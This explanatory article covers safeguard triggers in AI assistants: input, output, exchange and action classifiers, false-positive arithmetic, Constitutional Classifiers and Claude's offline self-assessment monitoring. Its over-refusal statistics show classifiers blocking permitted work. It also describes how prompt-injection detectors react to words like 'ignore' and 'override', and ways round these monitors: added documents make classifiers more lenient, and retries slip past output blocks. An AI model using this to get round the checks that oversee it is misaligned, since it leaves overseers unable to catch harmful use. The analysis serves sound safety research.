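# Input-side and output-side triggers for safeguards in AI assistants

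## Where a safeguard can step in, and how its errors are counted

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that answer written requests and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that run them add safeguards, which step in when a request, an answer or an action looks likely to contribute to harm. Each safeguard has a trigger, which is the check that determines whether to act, and a response, which is what the system then does. The system may show a warning, refuse, cut an answer short, pass the question to a weaker model, block an action or ask the user for permission.

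Most triggers are classifiers, models that score how likely a text is to belong to a category, here usually "harmful" or "harmless". The trigger fires when the score passes a threshold. An input trigger reads the user's prompt before the model answers. An output trigger reads the model's answer, either as the model writes it or afterwards. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together, and an action trigger reads a step that an agent (an assistant that can run commands, send emails and so on) is about to take. All of them sometimes fire on harmless text. How often that happens, and how much it affects the user, depends partly on which text the trigger reads.

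### One request, from prompt to answer

A user might clean a bathroom with bleach, then use an ammonia-based glass cleaner, and ask an assistant why the mixture is dangerous and what to do. Mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gases called chloramines. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* lists coughing, chest pain, shortness of breath and fluid in the lungs among the symptoms of exposure.

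The right answer is mostly first aid. The Northern New England Poison Center's *Bleach (Household)* advises anyone who has trouble breathing after mixing bleach with another chemical to get to fresh air right away and call 911. For ammonia released by household cleaners, the CDC, the US public health agency, also advises opening doors and windows and staying out until the gas is gone. The request is harmless and urgent, but nearly every noun in it could also appear in a question about making poison gas.

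Anthropic discusses a similar case in its published guidance for its model, Claude. It imagines 1,000 people asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or asking for safety reasons, so Claude can probably tell them which ones to keep apart and why. Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home. The user in the bathroom is an easier case than the general question because the chemicals have already been mixed.

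A check can run as soon as the prompt arrives, when only the user's message and any earlier conversation are available. It can detect that the message names two chemicals and describes an accident, but the model has not yet written anything, so the check has to predict the answer from the question. However, it can act before the user sees any of the answer. The developer decides whether it also acts before the model does any work. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people building agents, offers both options. The model can wait for the check to finish, or the two can run in parallel, which saves time but risks producing work that the system then discards.

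Next the model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output trigger that Anthropic built for this stage. At every token, the trigger estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the stream once the estimate exceeds a threshold. Early in the bleach answer, such a trigger may have only a sentence on how chloramine gas forms, because the model hasn't yet written the advice to leave the room. Holding back the answer until it is complete would remove that guesswork but make the user wait.

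An output trigger of this kind also works without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, an exchange classifier that first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches as it grows, still using the prompt as context. At the start, it therefore has only the prompt to work from, like an input trigger.

With an agent, the path from input to output includes a loop. To look up the nearest poison centre, for example, the model proposes a tool call, software carries it out, and the model reads the result as text before going on. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets developers place checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight, adding the agent's start-up and shutdown and the points just before and after each call to the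 model. OpenAI recommends pausing for human approval before side effects such as cancellations or shell commands.

| Where the check runs | What it can read | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's message and the earlier conversation | Possibly nothing |
| Answer, during writing | The words so far, and the prompt too if it is an exchange classifier | The user may have read part of the answer |
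| Answer, once complete | The whole answer, with or without the prompt | The user has waited for it, or has read it |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the data going to it | Earlier steps have taken effect, but this one has not |
| Tool response | Whatever the tool sent back | The tool has run, but the model has not read the result |

These points are active only if someone has switched them on. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a check for violent content on its input and output but not on its tools, so its tool calls are not scanned.

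### The same mistake under different responses

Developers can often choose the response separately from the trigger. When a check on a model in Foundry fires, it can either annotate the text, leaving the developer's own software to act on it, or annotate and block it. For agents, Microsoft offers only the second option, so every false positive blocks something. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists more responses. After a classifier fires, the company may add instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), stop the answer, warn the account holder or close the account. During the 2024 US election, it also showed a banner that directed people who wanted voting information to sources such as TurboVote.

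These interventions affect the user in the bathroom very differently. A banner with the poison centre's number above a normal answer does no harm and might help. Extra instructions to the model might make the answer stiffer. If an output trigger cuts the stream halfway, the damage depends on the order of the answer. If the model explains the chemistry before the first aid, the user may never see the first aid. A block at the prompt leaves a coughing person without any answer, and an account warning remains after the conversation ends.

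A block at the prompt also bypasses the model's own judgement. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, regardless of what the business deploying it has instructed. If an input trigger stops the request first, Claude cannot apply that rule, and the outcome depends on how well the classifier distinguishes requests about accidents from requests about weapons. Sharma and colleagues train for this distinction. The written rules they use to generate training examples list harmless topics, including the properties of household chemicals and the composition of cleaning products.

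The mildest response to a flag is a second check. Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade, in which a first check that needs little computation covers all traffic and a more intensive one examines only what the first has flagged. In their test on live traffic, the first check flagged about 5.5% and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the first check had refused requests by itself, it would have turned away about one in 18. Because the second check reviewed those flags, nearly all of them used some computing time but had no effect on the user.

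### Recall, false positives and precision

A false positive is a harmless request, answer or action that a trigger flags. It counts as one even if the developer set the trigger wide on purpose to leave a safety margin. People use four measures to describe a trigger's behaviour, and they are easy to confuse because each divides by a different total:

- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the trigger flags.
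- The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless requests that it flags.
- The flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags, rightly or wrongly.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful.

The first two describe the trigger on a given kind of request. Precision depends as well on how common harmful requests are. If p is their share of all requests, then

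precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of traffic that the trigger flags rightly. The denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly.

In a hypothetical example, a trigger with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 0.1% screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful. It flags 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Its precision is therefore 95 out of roughly 1,095, or about 9%. Despite its high recall and low FPR, the trigger flags more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one, because harmless requests are so much more common.

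When harmful requests are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate (FPR). Catching all 100 harmful requests would leave precision at about 9%, while halving the FPR instead would raise it to 16%. Right and wrong flags would be equal in number only if the trigger flagged about one harmless request in 10,500.

Conversely, a test set with many harmful examples makes precision look good. If half the requests are harmful, the same invented trigger has a precision of 99.9%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tests whether language models acting as judges can detect hidden manipulative intentions in other models' output, and it includes this calculation for those judges. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, precision was high only where such intentions were common, and it fell sharply once their share dropped to 5%, which is still 500 times the share in the example above. The invented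 trigger would have a precision of 98% at 5%, so those judges must have had far higher false positive rates.

Composite scores can hide a high false positive rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from an agent's early steps that the agent will end up acting unethically, and it pairs each unethical sequence with an ethical one. The score is F1, an average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small general-purpose model, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, while three purpose-built safety classifiers averaged between 0.175 and 0.261. But because half the sequences are ethical, a program that flagged everything would also score 0.667. The small model almost certainly did this, which would make its false positive rate 100%.

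### What a published flag rate leaves out

Measuring a false positive rate requires knowing which requests were harmless, and companies rarely establish that for live traffic. They instead publish the share of traffic that a system flagged or refused, which includes both correct and mistaken decisions.

The flag rate is sometimes close to the false positive rate (FPR), as in the worked example, where they are 0.11% and 0.10%. If 2% of the traffic were harmful instead, the same trigger would flag 2.0% of all traffic while its FPR stayed at 0.10%, and reading the flag rate as the FPR would overstate the errors twentyfold. A low flag rate does limit the share of all traffic that is wrongly interrupted, but it is not evidence that the trigger works, since a trigger that never fires has a flag rate of zero.

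The literature uses the term "false positive rate" loosely. Sharma and colleagues report that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which they call a substantial false positive rate. That label is reasonable, because it is implausible that nearly half of Claude's users were seeking weapons. They use the same term for an improved version's 1.74%, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many refusals were mistakes. Their best-known number, 0.38%, is a different quantity, the increase in refusals when classifiers guard a model that already refuses some requests by itself. In their sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 more refusals.

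Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with that 0.38% and call theirs substantially lower. Their figure is the share of queries flagged in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores live traffic without acting on it. The two studies also differ in their classifiers' subject matter and thresholds. The later paper's own results include a closer comparison, in which a system of the older design refuses 0.073% of production traffic and the new one refuses 0.050%. That improvement is much smaller than the difference between 0.38% and 0.05%.

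An average over all Claude.ai traffic also does not show how often particular groups are interrupted, such as people who ask about household chemicals, like the user with the bleach. Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers behind the 0.38% figure on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The model refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. These are not quite false positive rates, because the conversations were selected for being about chemistry, whether or not they were harmless. Exam questions give a closer estimate because they are harmless by design. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA.

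The chance of a false alarm also depends on how much activity is counted. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations and Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, but a user encounters errors over a whole day's work. If errors are independent, an FPR of 0.1% per request gives someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. At the same rate per step, an agent's task with 200 checked steps has about an 18% chance of being interrupted. Errors probably aren't independent, though, because a chemist will repeatedly set off a trigger that a novelist never does.

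## Triggers that read the user's prompt

Input triggers range from lists of forbidden phrases to language models almost as large as the one they protect. An elaborate example, which Anthropic has described in some detail, is the input classifier in its Constitutional Classifiers system from January 2025.

### From written rules to a score

Sharma and colleagues begin with written rules, which they call a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists nerve agents and similar substances. It also covers evading export controls and supplier checks. The permitted part is much longer and lists about 40 chemistry topics, including the safe handling of everyday chemicals and even "very basic or vague" information about chemical weapons. It also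 lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because this classifier should ignore them.

Next, a language model without the usual training to refuse writes prompts for every category, permitted and forbidden. The team automatically translates and paraphrases these prompts and rewrites them in the style of known attacks, which gives the classifier many wordings of the same request. It then adds harmless prompts obtained from contractors, not from Claude's users.

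The classifier is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the team fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for this job. It reads the entire conversation inside a fixed text that explains what counts as harmful and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The classifier completes the sentence with "harmful" or "not harmful", and the probability of each completion can serve as the score. The team started from a copy of Haiku that had been trained only to predict text. Copies with the usual training in harmless behaviour did worse, probably because that training teaches a model to treat whole subjects, such as explosives, as harmful, which conflicts with narrow rules.

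The last step is to choose the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within a fixed limit on false positives. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5% to the false positive rate. Adding training prompts from the permitted part of the rules led the system to catch over 40% more attacks, because a classifier that recognises harmless prompts better can use a stricter threshold without exceeding the limit. In early experiments, the team also cut false positives by finding subjects that the classifier flagged too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

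### Word lists, topic filters and injection detectors

A word-list trigger fires if a prompt contains a word or pattern from a list of suspicious ones. Shire and Kim (2026) built such a list in *PIDS-Bench* to detect prompt injection, an attack that uses text to try to override a model's instructions. On an ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts, the list flagged no harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. On a set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects, it flagged 337 (22.9%).

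Topic filters are classifiers that sort prompts by subject. Google's guidance for developers recommends input classifiers for keeping out content that an application isn't meant to handle, and lists ready-made services that score text for sensitive topics. Topic filters may suit a homework helper for children, but in a general assistant they catch too many harmless prompts. For example, Sharma and colleagues wrote an instruction for identifying conversations about chemistry. It covers the storage of dangerous chemicals such as bleach, and it counts a question about what to do after spilling acid on a lab coat as a request for chemistry information. They used it only to select test data, where its breadth did no harm. As a trigger, it would block people seeking help after a chemical accident.

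Prompt-injection detectors are usually small classifiers trained on a mixture of attacks and ordinary prompts. If "ignore" and "override" appear mostly in the attacks, a classifier can do well in training by reacting to those words, and can end up working something like a word list. Google describes an older case of the same problem. When its Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, first came out, it gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" appear in a lot of abuse, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as abuse.

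### What checking first saves

If an input trigger blocks a prompt before the model starts answering, the model writes nothing harmful, and the user never sees a partial answer that the system then withdraws. The check is also quick, because a model can read a whole prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it writes.

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives timings for a small cybersecurity model from the company Alias Robotics. An extra component reads the prompt and predicts in 58 milliseconds whether the model will refuse it. Generating the answer takes 2.6 seconds, about 45 times as long. The component caught 68.8% of the refusals at a false positive rate of 5%. Predicting refusals is different from detecting harm, since models also refuse harmless prompts. The component can also screen for harmful requests, which takes about 8 milliseconds, and when used this way it wrongly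 flagged 14 of 210 harmless prompts (6.7%).

A fast check doesn't necessarily save computing time, because it runs on every prompt and avoids an answer only when it fires. With the timings for refusal prediction, the check would have to stop at least one prompt in 45 to break even. Flags on ordinary traffic are much rarer. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, checking 10,000 prompts would take 580 seconds and save 13 seconds of generating answers.

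The prompt is also usually longer than the answer. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, Sharma and colleagues found that the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answer about 600, presumably because the input includes earlier turns and attached documents. Their input classifier therefore has to process about 32 times as much text as their output classifier. They estimate that the two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An input trigger is thus cheap compared with generating an answer, but because almost all traffic is harmless, the developer incurs an added cost in exchange for an early decision.

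### Guessing the answer from the question

A decision based only on the prompt is a guess about the answer, and the same prompt can have many answers. If an input trigger fires on the bleach question, that amounts to predicting that the answer would help someone make poison gas, but Claude would more likely tell the user to leave the bathroom and get some air. Anthropic's training method doesn't correct for this, because it labels each synthetic prompt by the rule used to generate it, not by what Claude would reply. A prompt that Claude would have refused or answered safely still counts as harmful.

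A trigger that runs before there is an answer has to rely on the prompt's topic, its vocabulary and any hints of the user's intent. For example, a user might write, "I used bleach, then an ammonia spray, and now I'm coughing. Can I ignore it?" A chemistry filter would fire on the topic, a list of poison ingredients would match "bleach" and "ammonia", and an injection detector might even fire on "ignore". Anthropic's classifier ought to let the question through, since its rules permit questions about household chemicals and forbid a much narrower set of subjects. But it learned those rules from examples, so it can still misclassify a message.

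Intent is the hardest of these to detect. The fixed prompt around the conversation instructs Anthropic's classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the hidden message is, and to flag anything it can't interpret. This rule makes sense because a trigger that reads only the answer can't judge an answer written in code. But it also produces false positives by design, such as when a child teaches the model a secret alphabet or a novelist teaches it an invented language.

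Because an input block bypasses the model, the model can't ask what the user means or answer the safe part of the request. Shire and Kim call such a block terminal, whereas a user may recover from a model's own mistaken refusal by rephrasing. A blocked user can also try rephrasing, if they can work out which words triggered the block.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much suspicious wording affects five injection detectors. They ran the detectors on 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words or phrases that are common in attacks. For comparison, they also ran them on 3,978 ordinary safe prompts and on the same 113 prompts with those words and phrases removed.

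| Detector | Flagged, ordinary safe prompts | Flagged, 113 prompts with trigger words | Flagged, same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues interpret the last column as causal evidence that the detectors react to words rather than intent. That looks right for ProtectAI v2, since removing the words eliminated more than half of its false positives. It is less convincing for LakeraGuard, which still flagged 47.7% of the prompts, about five times its rate on ordinary ones. Something else about these prompts must have triggered it, perhaps their subject or style. FMOPS and Deepset flag most harmless prompts regardless of content. The test also used only 113 prompts, so a rate near 50%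 could be off by about nine percentage points either way.

Words used in attacks, such as "ignore" and "override", are also common in some jobs. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) gives two examples from software documentation, ignoring whitespace when comparing files and overriding a default timeout. The paper tests defences built into the model, not separate triggers, but a detector trained on similar attacks would also have to tell such sentences apart from real attacks.

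Some classifiers handle these words much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a public collection of harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. Of the prompts with three, Granite flagged 10.62%, Qwen3Guard 3.54% and WildGuard 2.65%. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own classifier, flagged none. The rates are probably low partly because these are general safety classifiers, which look for many kinds of unsafe content, and "override" has little to do with most of it. But general classifiers can also miss more attacks. In Shire and Kim's results, Llama Guard 3-1B, a general classifier, flagged 18.0% of 1,472 harmless security prompts, compared with 21.6% for ProtectAI v2 and 80.4% for DeBERTa-PI, which are both injection detectors. However, it caught only 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test set, while ProtectAI v2 caught 86%.

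Shire and Kim also trained detectors of their own, which lets them say more about where the errors come from. Their best one flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test set. On 872 harmless prompts from public collections, which they had selected for being about security, instructions or AI behaviour, it flagged 31%. A higher threshold would rescue few of these, because the detector was usually wrong with great confidence. In one training run, 32% of all the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. No threshold brought false positives on the public prompts down to 10% while keeping the detector's overall accuracy at an acceptable level. (For that they required an F1 score of at least 0.95.)

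The obvious remedy for false positives is to train on harmless prompts that sound like attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) does this with prompts written for particular applications, such as one for Python programming. When Shire and Kim tried this remedy, it nearly eliminated false positives on harmless prompts they had written for the test, but most remained on prompts from public collections, and adding more training examples of the same kind didn't help. This result matters for Anthropic's method, which also depends heavily on synthetic harmless prompts. However, Anthropic's classifier is far larger than any that Shire and Kim tested, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of detection.

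These rates aren't estimates for ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose difficult prompts. They do show which users the errors would affect, and those users don't always write about security. A simple detector based on word frequencies flagged 25% of 250 harmless legal texts, drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases, and none of 250 medical ones.

### Earlier turns, attached files and stated professions

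A prompt often comes with other text, which some triggers read and others don't. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested process a single message, with no record of earlier ones. If the user with the bleach first describes the accident and then asks, "How much gas does that make?", such a detector judges the question alone, and it sounds worse without the accident. Anthropic's input classifier reads the whole conversation, including the system prompt, so it would take the accident into account. However, it is instructed to flag a conversation if any turn so far looks harmful, so a single misclassified message could keep triggering it after the user has changed the subject.

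The order of the text can also matter. Li and colleagues studied models trained to resist prompt injection, rather than separate detectors, and found that they refused the second of two harmless questions in the same prompt up to 90% of the time.

Attached documents can change a trigger's verdict in either direction. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as input triggers on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages like those an assistant might add after a search. Adding passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model. On average, in 72% of these changes the trigger stopped flagging the query, so the extra text made the triggers more lenient overall on these queries. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. The paper also reports changed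 verdicts on harmless queries, but its main experiment can't show whether documents reduce false positives, because it used only harmful queries.

In Shire and Kim's tests, false positives were more common when prompts had added text or formatting. They made three versions of each of 333 of their harmless security prompts: one inside a block of JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data), one surrounded by unrelated text, and one after an official-looking prefix. ProtectAI v2 flagged 45% of these versions, about twice its rate on the full set of harmless security prompts. DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them. Llama Guard 3-1B's rate rose only from 18% to 22%.

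The kind of document makes an even larger difference. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran injection detectors on harmless material that an agent might read. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, and 66.9% of those in another, τ-bench, whose outputs are in JSON. The flagged outputs contained no instructions; a typical one was a password confirmation. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged only 0.0% and 0.7% of the same two sets, so a detector can process such outputs with few false alarms. But a developer who tested ProtectAI v2 only on emails would underestimate how often it flags harmless data files that users attach.

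A stated profession is different because the trigger cannot check it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* suggests that blocked users rephrase their question or explain their legitimate purpose, so the company evidently thinks an explanation can help. It also advises developers to keep system prompts simple, because long ones full of conditions may look like an attempt to hide something. A system prompt that carefully describes who the users are and what they may ask could therefore backfire.

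Explaining a request also adds words to the prompt, and those words may themselves set off a trigger. In *The Autonomy Tax*, a model with a defence called SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of harmless samples that used trigger words in everyday settings, and 45% to 65% of those that used them alongside security terms. If separate detectors behave similarly, a penetration tester (someone paid to look for weaknesses in a client's systems) could make a false positive more likely by describing the job accurately. None of these studies changed only the user's stated profession, so they don't show how large the effect is for an input trigger, or whether the reassurance outweighs the added vocabulary. A cleaner who mentions her work when she asks about bleach probably risks little, while a chemist who does so adds another chemistry word to a prompt that already has several.

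## Triggers that read the model's answer

An output trigger checks only the model's answer, which includes the user's words only where the model repeats them. It has no access to the user's stated profession or attached files. A developer can run the check while the model writes or after it has finished. A check on a finished answer can run before or after the user sees the text. If it runs after, it can no longer prevent anything in that exchange, but it can still alert the company.

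### Predicting the whole answer from its beginning

Chat and coding assistants usually show an answer as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues wanted to preserve this, so their output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. The classifier is a fine-tuned language model with an added component, a value head, that converts the classifier's internal state at each token into a number. A standard formula turns this number into an estimated probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the probability passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

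The training data include complete answers, which a language model generated from the same written rules as the prompts. Each has one label, y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The label doesn't show at which sentence a harmful answer goes wrong. Instead, the training compares the label with the classifier's prediction after every token. For an answer of T tokens, it tries to minimise this loss:

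loss = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

Here p_k is the prediction after the first k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. This term is regularisation to stop the classifier from losing its existing ability to model language as it fits the labels.

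Training a classifier with the finished answer's label on every partial answer teaches it to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Suppose that 30% of the training answers that start with "Chloramine gas forms when" are harmful. The classifier has to give those identical words the same score each time, and a score of 0.3 minimizes the total binary cross-entropy (BCE) loss at that point. As the answers diverge, the scores should move towards 0 or 1.

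### Why a single high score matters so much

Once the system has stopped an answer, no later sentence can show that it was harmless. Whether an answer is stopped therefore depends on its highest score at any token, not its average or final score. Sharma and colleagues build this into the training with a running maximum, so the prediction after token k is the highest score so far.

Suppose a harmless answer of 600 tokens scores 0.01 at every token except token 40, where it scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the user loses the remaining 560 tokens. Training on the raw scores would barely penalize this error, because the spike raises the sum of the BCE terms only from about 6.0 to 8.3. With the running maximum, the 0.9 carries forward to every later token, and the sum is about 1,292.

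The opposite mistake, raising the score too slowly on a harmful answer, adds less to the loss because the loss is large only until the score rises. Training with the running maximum therefore favours a classifier that keeps its score low until the evidence is strong. Sharma and colleagues found that this training improved performance.

They don't use it from the start, because only the highest-scoring token then receives any correction, which can make training unstable. They blend the two methods instead. If s_k is the raw score at token k, then

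p_k = (1 − ω) × s_k + ω × max(s_1, …, s_k)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, the classifier is learning under the same rule that will apply in use.

### A safe answer to an alarming question

An output trigger has the clearest advantage over an input trigger when a question sounds dangerous but the answer is harmless. The bleach question might set off an input trigger, but first-aid advice looks nothing like instructions for a weapon. An output trigger also lets the model use its judgement first. If the model refuses a request or answers only the safe part, the trigger has nothing to stop.

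An output trigger should help many of the people whom injection detectors flag by mistake, because their questions sound worse than the answers they need. A programmer who asks how to override a default timeout gets an answer about timeouts. A penetration tester's description of the job might set off an input trigger, but it probably won't appear in the answer. The answer may still contain working attack code, though, so an output trigger does much less for people whose legitimate work requires alarming answers.

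### The costs of checking during writing

Checking the answer at each new token takes little extra computation, because the classifier stores its intermediate results and only has to process the new token. Sharma and colleagues' two classifiers are the same size, and the answer makes up about 3% of the text they read, so the output classifier accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the 23.7% added computation. The figure is probably higher when the answer is streamed, because this estimate assumes that the classifier reads each answer in one go, and hundreds of small steps use the hardware less efficiently.

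Delay is harder to avoid. If the system releases each token immediately, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the score passes the threshold. Sharma and colleagues checked how often this happened with 10,000 answers to attempted attacks. They took each answer that the output classifier had blocked, cut it off at the token where its score first crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge the text the user would have seen. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts. In a public test of an earlier prototype, a fault in the delivery software also allowed participants to receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

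A developer can hold text back so that the classifier can score it before the user sees it. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back the latest 50 makes the user wait one second longer, and holding back a whole 600-token answer makes the user wait 12 seconds. A short buffer could also reduce false positives, if the developer required the score to stay high for several tokens before stopping the stream. Sharma and colleagues describe a different rule, which stops the stream the first time the score crosses the threshold.

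If a system stops an answer whenever any token's score crosses a threshold, a 600-token answer has 600 chances of a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-600,000 chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, the system would wrongly stop about 0.1% of harmless 600-token answers and 1% of harmless 6,000-token ones. Real scores aren't independent, because the text up to token 301 is almost the same as the text up to token 300, so the risk grows more slowly with length. Still, a long answer has more chances of a false alarm than its first paragraph alone. A false positive rate measured on short chat replies may therefore underestimate the rate for reports or long programs.

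The output classifier also shares an allowance for errors with the input classifier, because Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds using limits for the whole system. Besides the limit on multi-turn conversations, they allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries and an increase of up to 5% on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts for measuring excessive refusals. Harmless answers that the output classifier stops use up some of this allowance, which leaves less for the input classifier.

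### When a harmless answer breaks off

A false positive from an output trigger can cut an answer off partway, leaving the user with a fragment they might act on, which a refusal would not do. For example, an answer about a medicine may state the usual dose first and then explain who should take less. If the stream stops between the two, the visible part is accurate but unsafe for some readers. Unless the interface makes clear that the answer is incomplete, the user may not realise that anything is missing.

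Fragments are even harder for software to use. A program that requests a JSON record can't use half of one, and a coding assistant that stops in the middle of a function can leave a file that doesn't run. The user or developer has also waited for the tokens and may have paid for them.

Asking again is more likely to get past a mistaken block on the answer than one on the prompt. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the second answer will differ and may stay below the threshold, whereas an input classifier will normally give the same prompt the same score. But if the subject itself raises the score, the second answer may also be cut off, perhaps at a different sentence, and the user will have waited twice.

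### Answers that look worse without the question

An output trigger that reads only the answer lacks the context that explains it. For example, in computing, a running program is called a process, and a process can have a parent and children, so "Kill the parent first, or it will keep producing children" is ordinary advice about a server. The question would make this clear, but a classifier that reads only the answer has to infer it from the surrounding words, and there may not be any if this is the first sentence.

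Quotation causes similar trouble. If a user asks for a translation of a threatening letter, a correct answer is also a threatening letter. If a user asks which phrases in a phishing email should have made them suspicious, the answer may repeat most of the email. With fiction, the sign that the text is harmless may appear only in the prompt. When a novelist asks for a ransom note in a kidnapper's voice, the model doesn't label the note as fiction, because the novelist already knows it is.

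Technical detail can also make an answer look more dangerous than it is. Sharma and colleagues saw this in the language model that graded answers in their tests by comparing each one with a list of topics a harmful answer would cover. Long answers could score highly because of their length, even when technical details and tangents made them much less useful than their scores suggested. The grader also had difficulty separating general knowledge from usable instructions. It only scored tests and never blocked anyone, so these results aren't a false positive rate for the output classifier. But the classifier has a similar task, and a toxicology lecture would mention many of the same topics as a harmful recipe.

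Unusual writing may raise the score too. The output classifiers did better on a set of unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect that some of the unfamiliar attacks made the model write less coherently, which made its answers look more suspicious. If they are right, harmless answers that look odd, such as experimental poetry or a transcript of garbled speech, might score higher than they should. Sharma and colleagues did not test this directly.

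Missing context can also hide harm. If the whole answer is "Yes, about twice as much", an output trigger has almost nothing to classify. An exchange classifier addresses both problems by reading the prompt along with the answer.

### Replacing a finished answer

A check that runs on the complete answer doesn't have to predict what the model will write, and if it runs before the user sees the text, it leaves no partial answer on the screen. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a very simple version in a safety layer of about 200 lines of Python. The layer first scores the prompt's risk from 0 to 4 using word patterns. Innocent uses of violent words, such as "kill a process", lower the score unless the prompt also resembles an attack. If the score reaches the threshold and the finished reply looks like a set of instructions, the layer replaces the reply with a short refusal and a safe alternative.

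Requiring both signs should reduce false positives, because an alarming question alone is not enough to trigger a replacement. The weakness is that numbered steps, code and quantities all count as instructions, and first aid often comes in numbered steps. If "bleach", "ammonia" and "gas" pushed the prompt over the threshold, the layer would let through a conversational paragraph on how chloramines form but replace a clear list that began with getting out of the room. The user would at least receive a complete message, and the safe alternative might even contain the right advice.

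### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

A check can also run after the user has received the answer. Anthropic's plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for more dangerous models, lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring separately. In October 2026 the company described a new offline monitoring method, which it had been using since June.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Claude judges the whole conversation, so the check is not strictly limited to the answer.

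The user doesn't see the assessment. Business Today reports that the results go to offline review and that the method doesn't block anything by itself, since Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards for that. The method runs on a large part of Claude's traffic worldwide.

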